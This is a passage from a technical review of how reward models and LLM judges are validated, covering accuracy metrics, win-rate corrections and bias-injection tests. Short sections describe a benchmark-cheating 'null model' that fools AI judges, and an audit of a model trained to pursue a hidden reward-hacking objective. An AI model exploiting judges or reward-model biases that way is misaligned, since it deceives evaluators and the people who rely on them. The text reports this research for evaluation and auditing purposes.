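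The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, a version of DPO in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to label. They compared the policies by their highest ratings from the gold model. The judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, with the smallest policy as the exception, and their average lead was 126 Elo points. By the end of training, ratings had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with the others.

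This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct judges learned by imitating the gold model's verdicts and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. A second comparison avoids that problem by using two versions of the same reasoning judge. The judge's agreement with the gold model rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but a copy saved at 79.2% trained a higher-rated policy than the final version did. Another training run might not repeat this result.

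Accuracy was still a useful predictor across a wider range of judges. Training a direct judge on the gold model's labels raised its policy's peak rating from 476 to 961. Accuracy was less reliable as a predictor among judges that were already fairly accurate, which are the ones developers would choose between.

There are good reasons to doubt the gold model's ratings here. It belonged to the same model family as all the judges, and it gave direct verdicts, like the judges that did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when stories become unlike those in the training data, judges may fall back on the preferences of the language models they started as. If the gold model and the direct judges share those preferences, policies trained by direct judges would get high ratings for reasons unrelated to what readers want. The researchers did not test this. In one setting, 94% of the stories from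 the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line. The gold model could not penalise this repetition across prompts because it compared only two stories at a time.

In the outside check described earlier, a second judge preferred the direct side in 42 of 80 comparisons overall, but it favoured different sides in the two settings. The direct side won 17 of 40 comparisons when mid-sized judges had trained the policies, and 25 of 40 when the largest judges had.

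### Which findings rest on people

Much of the evidence against held-out accuracy depends on gold models, which researchers validate largely by their own held-out accuracy.

| Study | Source of the labels for measuring accuracy | Measure of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
| Razin and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
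| Raychev and colleagues | A gold model | The same gold model |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly checks of correctness | Mostly tests of skill |
| Dou and colleagues | Benchmark rankings and manual annotation | 20 tests of skill |
| Frick and colleagues | Votes by users | Votes by users |

The story-writing gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. A judge that agrees with the gold model on 82.3% of the same pairs could agree with the votes on anything from 61% to 97% of them, depending on whether it departs from the gold model where that model matches the votes or where it doesn't. For the 79.2% judge, the range is 58% to nearly 100%. The less accurate judge may therefore have been the better judge of what readers liked, which could explain why it produced the better policy. These figures cover only human-written stories, and nobody measured how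 often the gold model agrees with readers about the stories that the policies wrote.

This problem weakens claims about which judge is better more than it weakens the claim that accuracy can fail to predict the outcome. Razin and colleagues prove their results for any true reward, so the results don't depend on ArmoRM resembling people. Similarly, if the target were exactly one of the reward models that Wen, Lou and colleagues trained, accuracy would still leave much of the outcome unexplained, although we can't tell from the experiments how large the effect would be with people. But the conclusion that direct judges train better story-writers depends on trusting the gold model's scores for unusual stories.

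Most of the tests of skill check answers against a key or run the code, so they provide independent support and make it unlikely that the whole problem is an artefact of gold models. But they measure whether a policy solves problems, and a reward model that captures people's tastes perfectly might do little to improve a policy's mathematics.

Frick and colleagues' study is the only one of these in which people judged the trained policies. Its results suggest that accuracy on real users' choices predicts those judgements, and that RewardBench scores are unreliable for choosing among leading reward models. Both findings come from the same nine policies, which were trained with mild optimisation. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the human vote with policies trained by PPO or online DPO, the methods for which the evidence from gold models and tests of skill is most worrying.

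## Language models as judges of the result

Frick and colleagues had people vote on the policies they trained. Most teams instead use a language model, known as an LLM judge, to decide each comparison, and report the share that their policy won.

### From prompt to win rate

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. According to *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains criteria such as correctness or readability, the output or outputs to judge, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may score one output, compare two or rank several, and it may also explain its decision.

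To test a policy, researchers usually take a fixed set of prompts and collect an answer to each from the policy and from a baseline, such as the same model before preference training. The judge reads the prompt and both answers and names the better one. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful researchers ask again with the order reversed, and count a tie if the verdict changes. A tie usually counts as half a win. If a policy wins 240 of 500 comparisons in both orders, loses 160 in both, and ties the other 100, its win rate is $(240 + 50)/500$, or 58%.

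Scoring one answer at a time avoids the problem of order but gives coarse results. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges separately rate the two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, the same score in 42.5% and a lower score in 7.4%. Ratings also varied from run to run, and even the most consistent judges gave an answer their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that assigns a probability of 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 then gives 4.4 every time.

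To show that the judge can be trusted, papers often report its rate of agreement with people on a small sample, or cite an earlier study that measured this. Many cite the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with follow-ups. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), that paper found that strong judges agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time. Newer judges do not reach that standard everywhere. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges, 11 of them small open models, and reported that they were acceptable substitutes for a person in only 35% of the combinations of judge and dataset.

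### A 60% win rate for two equal models

Even a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can report a badly wrong win rate. Suppose people would prefer the new policy's answer in exactly half of 1,000 comparisons. The judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes from the new policy, but only 70% of the time when it comes from the baseline. It agrees with people on 450 + 350 comparisons, which is 80%. But it gives the new policy 450 correct wins and 150 incorrect ones, so it reports a win rate of 60% instead of 50%. A judge that was right 80% of the time in both cases would have the same agreement rate and would report the correct win rate.

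The 90% is the judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, and the 70% is its specificity, $q_0$. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

| True win rate | Win rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge makes a policy with a true win rate of 40% look like an improvement, even though people prefer the baseline. It also shrinks real differences, so a ten-point gain appears as six points.

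Reversing the order of the answers does not fix this, because the errors favour one model regardless of its position. They can arise whenever the new policy has more of something the judge overrates, such as length. A sample of human judgments would reveal the problem if researchers reported which way the disagreements went, and not only the 80% agreement rate. In 200 of these comparisons, the judge would wrongly favour the new policy about 30 times and the baseline about 10 times.

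### Correcting the win rate

Researchers who know both rates can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the judge above, a reported 60% gives $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.5$, as it should.

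The correction divides by a number below one, so it magnifies any error in its inputs. If the two rates were 60% and 55%, the denominator would be 0.15, and a three-point error in the reported win rate would become a 20-point error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges like this one.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's two rates and the rest to check the result. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the win rates of six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide, extending roughly 9 to 13 points on either side of each estimate.

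Researchers need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the outputs they are judging. Lee and colleagues let the share of winning answers differ between the human sample and the test, but assume that the two rates stay the same, since researchers usually keep the same judge and prompt. That is a weak reason in preference learning, because training changes the answers, and a judge's errors can depend on an answer's length and style. Suppose both rates were 80% before training, but longer answers then raised sensitivity to 90% and lowered specificity to 70%. If two models were equally good, the judge would give one of them a 60% win rate, and correcting this with the outdated rates would move it to 67%, further from the true 50%.

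*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes this assumption. It used a judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. On a labelled sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied these rates to pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the sample contained no such pairs, and they call this plausible but untested. If similar comments are rare, a small difference in the judge's error rate could change the result a lot. For example, if the judge marked 5% of human pairs as similar, correcting for its errors would lower the estimate to about 2%. But if it wrongly marked 5% of dissimilar human pairs as similar, instead of the 3% found in the sample, the true rate would be zero.

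### Faults that researchers have measured

A language model can give different verdicts when it judges the same two answers more than once. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its most common verdict for that task, and the two judges agreed 76% of the time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary comparisons.

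Yagubyan also reports a bias towards the first answer. For GPT-4o-mini, answer A won the majority of verdicts in 21 of the 29 tasks. But Yagubyan says the order was random and also treats A as the answer shown first, which makes both findings hard to interpret. If A was always the same answer, it may have won because it was better. If A was whichever answer came first, the 86% measures how consistently the judge favoured a position and is weak evidence of which answers it preferred.

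Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average, out of 100. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is remarkably high for this kind of task, so disagreement between people does not explain the models' low correlations with their scores.

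Using several different judges may help more than rerunning one. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that scores for emotional support varied about 15 times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. They consider human ratings too unreliable to be the standard here, and rely partly on agreement between judges from different developers. Such agreement can show that the judges are measuring something in common, but DeShong and colleagues point out that judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

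Judges also tend to favour long answers. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used judges to compare persuasive arguments, and for some comparisons matched the arguments to within five characters in length to control for this. People favour length too, so removing its effect completely could make a judge less like the people it replaces.

According to DeShong and colleagues, earlier studies found that judges recognise and favour their own output, and later work linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge. They tested judges on a coaching system for dental hygiene students, and none met their criterion for favouring its own model family. The criterion required a statistically clear gap, so the test could have missed a small one. A related problem, preference leakage, can arise when the judge, or a closely related model, also generated the policy's training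 data.

Judges fail most severely on outputs designed to fool them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The reply contains text crafted to confuse the judge about what it is comparing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular automatic benchmark, the null model's length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, though people would have rejected its reply. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show whether it can be fooled in this way.

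### When a judge is as good as another person

People also disagree with the majority, so a judge that matches it 70% of the time may be no worse than the person it replaces. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. Researchers leave out one person. For each item, they check whether the judge or that person agrees better with everyone else. If the two do equally well, both get credit.
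3. They test whether the judge's share of credited items is above the person's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, which reflects the lower cost of a judge. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than the left-out person 15 times, worse 20 times, and equally well 65 times. The judge gets credit for 80% of the items and the person for 85%. The judge wins clearly with the allowance for experts ($p \approx 0.006$) but does not win with the allowance for crowdworkers, although the labels are the same. The result therefore depends partly on how much accuracy researchers are willing to give up for a cheaper label.

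Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the 80% figure, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time and did not pass. The MT-Bench sample had only about two expert labels per comparison, so a shortage of data may partly explain this.

Bamberger and colleagues used the test to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of arguments for banning single-use plastics. They recruited 288 people, who each compared ten pairs of arguments from a set of 50 pairs. The judge did at least as well as a left-out person 84.1% of the time. But a judge that chose at random would score about 70%, because ties count in the judge's favour and people agreed with each other on only 56% of these comparisons.

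It is fairer to compare how often the judge and a typical person each agree with the majority. If two people agree 56% of the time, the earlier formula for the limits on accuracy implies that a typical person agrees with the majority on at most 67% of comparisons. The judge agreed with the majority on 72%, which suggests that it predicted the group's choices better than a typical person would. But with only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%.

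The test by Calderon and colleagues requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in preference data. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's label, and measure how agreement among the three changes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge passes if they can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

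The results depend heavily on the task. On the MultiPref preference data, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro's label replaced a person's. On a dataset about loneliness, it fell from 0.90 to 0.57. Of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 35.3% passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 47.3% passed when each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods. The lower figure is the safer guide, because trying several methods gives a judge several chances to pass.

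There is good evidence that some language models judge better than an individual person. Of the 71 combinations that passed with the standard prompt, 49 raised the level of agreement. On an image dataset that also had known right answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with one another. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge labelling at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on the plastics arguments was 0.118, below that minimum. Omar and colleagues also list bias shared by people and judges as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

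A judge can pass a replacement test and still report an unfair win rate. Suppose two models each write the better answer half the time, and people each pick the better answer 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time when the first model wrote it, and 70% of the time when the second did, is just as accurate overall. But it would report a 60% win rate for the first model instead of 50%.

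### When more than one verdict is acceptable

All these checks compare the judge's answer with a single answer that a person had to choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater thinks more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, and the other 40% think it is clearly not toxic. If the undecided raters all choose "toxic" when forced to decide, the majority label is "toxic". If only a quarter of them do, 15% of all raters choose "toxic" and the majority label is "not toxic". The raters hold the same views in both cases, but a judge that labels the comment "toxic" is marked correct only in the first.

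This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate toxicity, and found that the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several acceptable ratings. In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, the largest loss in performance was 31%. They suggest asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for raters who would accept either answer.

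The same problem affects win rates. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the new policy's answer is clearly better in 30, clearly worse in 30, and just as good in 40. The judge gets all the clear cases right and picks the new policy's longer answer in the other 40. It reports a win rate of 70%, though none of its verdicts is unreasonable. People forced to choose would split the 40 equal pairs evenly, so they would agree with the judge on 80 comparisons but give the new policy a win rate of 50%.

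Counting every acceptable verdict as correct would make this judge look perfect, but its win rate would still be misleading. The better remedy is to let both people and judges declare a tie, because judges readily pick a winner between answers they can hardly tell apart. In Yagubyan's tests, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

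### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting a judge takes human labels, which researchers could instead use to estimate the win rate directly. Suppose researchers measure the rates of the earlier judge, 90% and 70%, on 200 comparisons labelled by people. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate for two equal models has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%. The 200 human labels alone would give a narrower interval, about 43% to 57%.

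*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another correction, called PPI++, which makes better use of the labels:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the win rate from people's labels on a sample of outputs, and $p_{\text{sample}}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's win rates on that sample and on all outputs. If the judge gives the policy 63% on the sample but 60% overall, the sample probably overstates the policy's win rate slightly, so the formula lowers $\bar Y$. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The sample must resemble the full set of outputs, which a random draw ensures.

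With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance of this estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For two equally good models and a judge that is equally accurate on both, $\rho$ is twice the accuracy minus one. The table shows how many human labels, combined with the judge's verdicts, give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

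| Judge's accuracy | Labels needed with the Rogan–Gladen formula | Labels needed with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,250 | 840 |
| 80% | 1,778 | 640 |
| 90% | 563 | 360 |
| 95% | 235 | 190 |

Even in this favourable case, therefore, a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time saves at most 36% of the labels. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, a judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time to save any labels. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

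*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge recognises 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, PPI++ saves about 39% of the labels. Developers of the strongest models are the most likely to face this limit.

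## Injecting known biases and testing whether they are found or resisted

Researchers can pad an answer about tenancy law with 50 useless words and test whether a reward model favours the padding, or whether an analyst can discover that it does. Because they know exactly what they added, the correct result is known even though nobody knows everything a user wants from the answer. The test needs no gold model, but it covers only the distortion the researchers created.

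Researchers can alter the training pairs or corrupt the labels to test whether a training method resists the distortion. They can edit the outputs that a trained model judges to see which features affect its judgments. They can also train a hidden rule into a model and test whether an analyst's methods uncover it.

### Biased training pairs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, compared an ordinary reward model with Con-J, a judge that writes an explanation before it names the better answer. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. To train Con-J, the researchers had it write several judgements of each pair of answers, sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label, and used DPO to make the matching ones more likely.

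The bias experiment used mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so correctness alone should settle every comparison. The researchers then planted a bias in a share $\gamma$ of the training pairs. To create a length bias, they had GPT-4o restate the correct answer and added the restatement to the end. To create a format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language.

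When $\gamma = 1$, "choose the correct answer" and "choose the longer answer" fit the training labels almost equally well. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed, where the wrong answer had the padding or the everyday language. A model that has learned to prefer length will do badly on the reversed pairs.

Without a planted bias, Con-J and the ordinary reward model were about equally accurate, choosing the correct answer in 85.0% and 84.8% of pairs respectively. Con-J did better when the training data was biased. Its explanations seem to have helped, since a version trained to give only verdicts did about as well as Con-J on unaltered pairs but significantly worse on reversed pairs once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2 for format and 0.33 for length.

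The table shows accuracy on unaltered pairs after training in which every pair carried the length bias.

| Version of Con-J | Correct answer was longer | Correct answer was not longer |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Verdicts only | 83.0% | 47.1% |

If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the verdict-only version would have the higher average accuracy, 65% against 63%, even though it did worse than guessing when the correct answer was not longer. A team that looked only at average accuracy would have missed the bias.

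The planted length bias also involved formatting. The longer answers gained a numbered list because the prompt for the extra text told GPT-4o to list the answer's key points that way.

Some of Con-J's resistance also came from tendencies it had before this training. In one test with the format bias, the untrained version was right on 85.6% of the pairs where Con-J did better than the ordinary reward model, and on 49.8% of those where it did worse. This resistance helps when the new data are biased, but if the labels recorded a real preference for everyday language, it would stop the model from learning that preference.

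### Wrong labels

AlpacaFarm's flipped labels and B-Pref's error-prone teachers are simple versions of this design. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a richer version with labels that record how much better one answer is than another, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Its reward model learns cut-off points along with the rewards. For example, it might learn that a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to "slightly better" and a gap of 2 to "significantly better".

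They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels in one of two ways. Shift noise moved a label one step up or down with equal chance, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven values. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another test of reward models.

| Corrupted labels | Shift noise: RewardBench | Shift noise: RM-Bench | Random noise: RewardBench | Random noise: RM-Bench |
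|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shift noise did little damage even when it affected every label. Afsharrad and colleagues say the learned cut-offs absorb the bias, which they call systematic. A simpler explanation is that a one-step shift never reverses a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but not into "slightly worse", and the benchmarks test only which answer the model prefers.

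The shifts also go up as often as down, so the method has no consistent bias to adjust for. An annotator who always favoured the first answer by one step would be a harder test. The version of the method in this experiment could not adjust for that annotator, because it forces the cut-offs for the two answers to be mirror images.

Random noise is more harmful, but a 25% rate reverses only about 11% of the labels, because a random replacement contradicts the original preference three times in seven. The paper describes performance at this rate as matching the clean baseline, although the RewardBench score was four points lower. That drop may be due to chance, since the score with shift noise also varied by almost four points between the 75% and 100% rates. The researchers added noise only when training their own method, so the experiment does not show that the method resists noise better than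 an ordinary reward model.

### Edited answers

Researchers can test a finished model by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the model's choice changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs in which one answer had more of it than the other. They compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority choice of three people.

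They report two measures. Skew is how often a model prefers the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority make different choices:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the answer with more of the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human majority.

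High skew is not a fault if people share the preference. The reward models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Length was a clearer problem. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 26.4% of pairs. The language-model judges preferred sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

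A model can prefer flattering answers as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. If a model and the human majority each preferred the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs, they might have chosen the same 50 or the opposite 50. The reward models' skew towards sycophancy was close to people's, but their miscalibration, the share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority, was 40.6%.

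Some of that miscalibration may come from the human labels. If three people choose at random between two answers, about 75% of their votes will match the majority, or slightly fewer if they can also declare a tie. The share was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so people agreed on individual pairs barely more than they would by chance. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), though the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

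### Why the edit must change only one feature

If an edit changes two things, either could have caused a change in the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of added length has this problem. The short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also recommends exercising for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. It therefore contains more advice and jargon as well as more words, so a model may prefer it for reasons other than length.

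Rewriting can also change parts of an answer unrelated to the chosen feature. A language model asked to make an answer longer may fix its spelling too. Suppose the extra length has no effect on the reward but the corrected spelling adds 0.5. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the extra length raised the reward.

To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compared the two rewrites. Both would have correct spelling, so the extra 0.5 would cancel. But this does not remove side effects of the feature itself. If lengthening adds a fact and shortening deletes it, the two rewrites still differ by that fact.

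The prompt printed in the paper for removing lists is identical to the one for removing flattery. This may be only a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, their list comparisons did not isolate the effect of formatting.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another. A second language model then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. Explanations that sound plausible often fail this test. For one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

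A suggestion can also pass because of a poor edit. In one example, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the suggested feature is an invitation to say which type of wave they mean. The rewriting model added this invitation in place of an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the reward rose by 2.5. Removing a similar invitation from the other answer lowered the reward by only 0.3, so much of the rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

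He and colleagues checked the edits by having two language models grade rewrites of 50 pairs. The average grades were above 9 out of 10 for both additions and removals, so the wave example may be unusual. But a few edits can be bad even when the average is high, and those may produce the largest changes in reward.

Another check is to recalculate the result using only edits that pass an audit. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) did this for answers rewritten in an emotional tone. The share of unchanged verdicts shifted by at most a few percentage points, for example from 42% to 43% for Claude Opus on sad rewrites, so poor rewriting probably did not cause the effect.

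The same study includes both edits that should change a judge's verdict and edits that should not. Adding fake citations should not change the verdict, but it changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes out its judgement. Inserting a fallacy into the better answer should reverse the verdict, and Opus detected the fallacy 93% of the time. Researchers need both kinds of edit, because a judge that ignored every change would look perfectly robust to fake citations.

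### Hidden rules and objectives

In another design, the analyst does not know what the researchers planted. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) used this design in some of their tests of *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which summarises preference data as a short list of written rules. A language model proposes rules that might explain the labels, and the method keeps those that fit best. A language model then tries to reproduce the labels using only those rules.

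One paper labelled some synthetic pairs by rules such as preferring cats to dogs. A language model is unlikely to guess these rules without seeing the data, so it cannot succeed by relying on its usual idea of a good answer. The paper labelled other pairs by rules that contradict what people usually want. In both cases, the language model reproduced the labels much better with the recovered rules than without them.

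This success does not prove that the method found the original rule. If every pair compared a cat with a dog, "prefer the more independent pet" might reproduce the labels just as well as "prefer cats", but the two rules would rank tortoises differently. Researchers who planted the rule can compare its wording with that of the recovered rule, but with real preference data they can check only how well a rule fits.

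In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of giving whatever answers reward models supposedly favour, even when users would not want them. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also exploited others that were only described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

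Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its internal weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The audit shows that people can discover a planted objective if they have enough access. But the training data contained written descriptions of the biases, which developers should not expect to have when a bias arises by accident.

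*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent found behaviours more easily when researchers had planted them through documents than by training the model on examples of the behaviour. The success rate therefore depends on how researchers plant a behaviour as well as on the investigator's skill.

### What 30 successes out of 30 would show

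Suppose an analyst finds all 30 biases that researchers planted. If the method misses a share $m$ of such biases, and the trials are independent, the chance of finding all 30 is $(1-m)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%. If the analyst had found 29 of the 30, the limit would be about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 successes without a miss.

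The trials must be independent. If an investigator found the hidden behaviour in all 56 *AuditBench* models, the formula would give a limit of about 5%. But each of the 14 behaviours appears in several models, and an investigator who can find one in the first model can probably find it in the rest. With only 14 independent trials, the limit would be 19%.

An analyst who reported every imaginable bias would find all 30 planted ones, so a perfect detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. Researchers should therefore include models with no planted bias and count how often the analyst reports one.

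The limit also applies only to biases of the same kind as the planted ones. Suppose half of a reward model's natural biases resemble the planted ones and the method finds them all, while the other half are subtler and it finds none. The method would score 30 out of 30 in the test but miss half of the natural biases, and planting more biases of the same kind would not reveal this.

Planted biases are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can plant only what they have already thought of, and usually choose something with a short name, such as length or jargon. An analyst is likely to look for the same things. A natural bias may have no name, or may appear only when several features occur together.

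Planted biases can also be much stronger than natural ones. Ye and colleagues planted their bias in every training pair at $\gamma = 1$. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for natural imbalances in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Lower settings of $\gamma$ are more realistic. If the longer answer is correct in half of the unaltered pairs, then $\gamma = 0.33$ makes it correct in about two thirds of all pairs, similar to the natural imbalance for lists. But even the weak imbalance for jargon may affect reward models, which preferred jargon in 47.5% of the edited pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data, but the models may also have acquired this preference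 before preference training. Adding the same weak imbalance to otherwise balanced data would help separate these explanations.

Machine-written edits can also be unrealistically clean. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used language models to edit test items for text classifiers. The classifiers often did better on items edited by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the originals, and the paper suggests these edits may be too easy. A reward model might likewise resist obvious padding but reward an answer that a person has skilfully lengthened.

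### Removing a feature that people want

After finding a bias, researchers often try to train it away. Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
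| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

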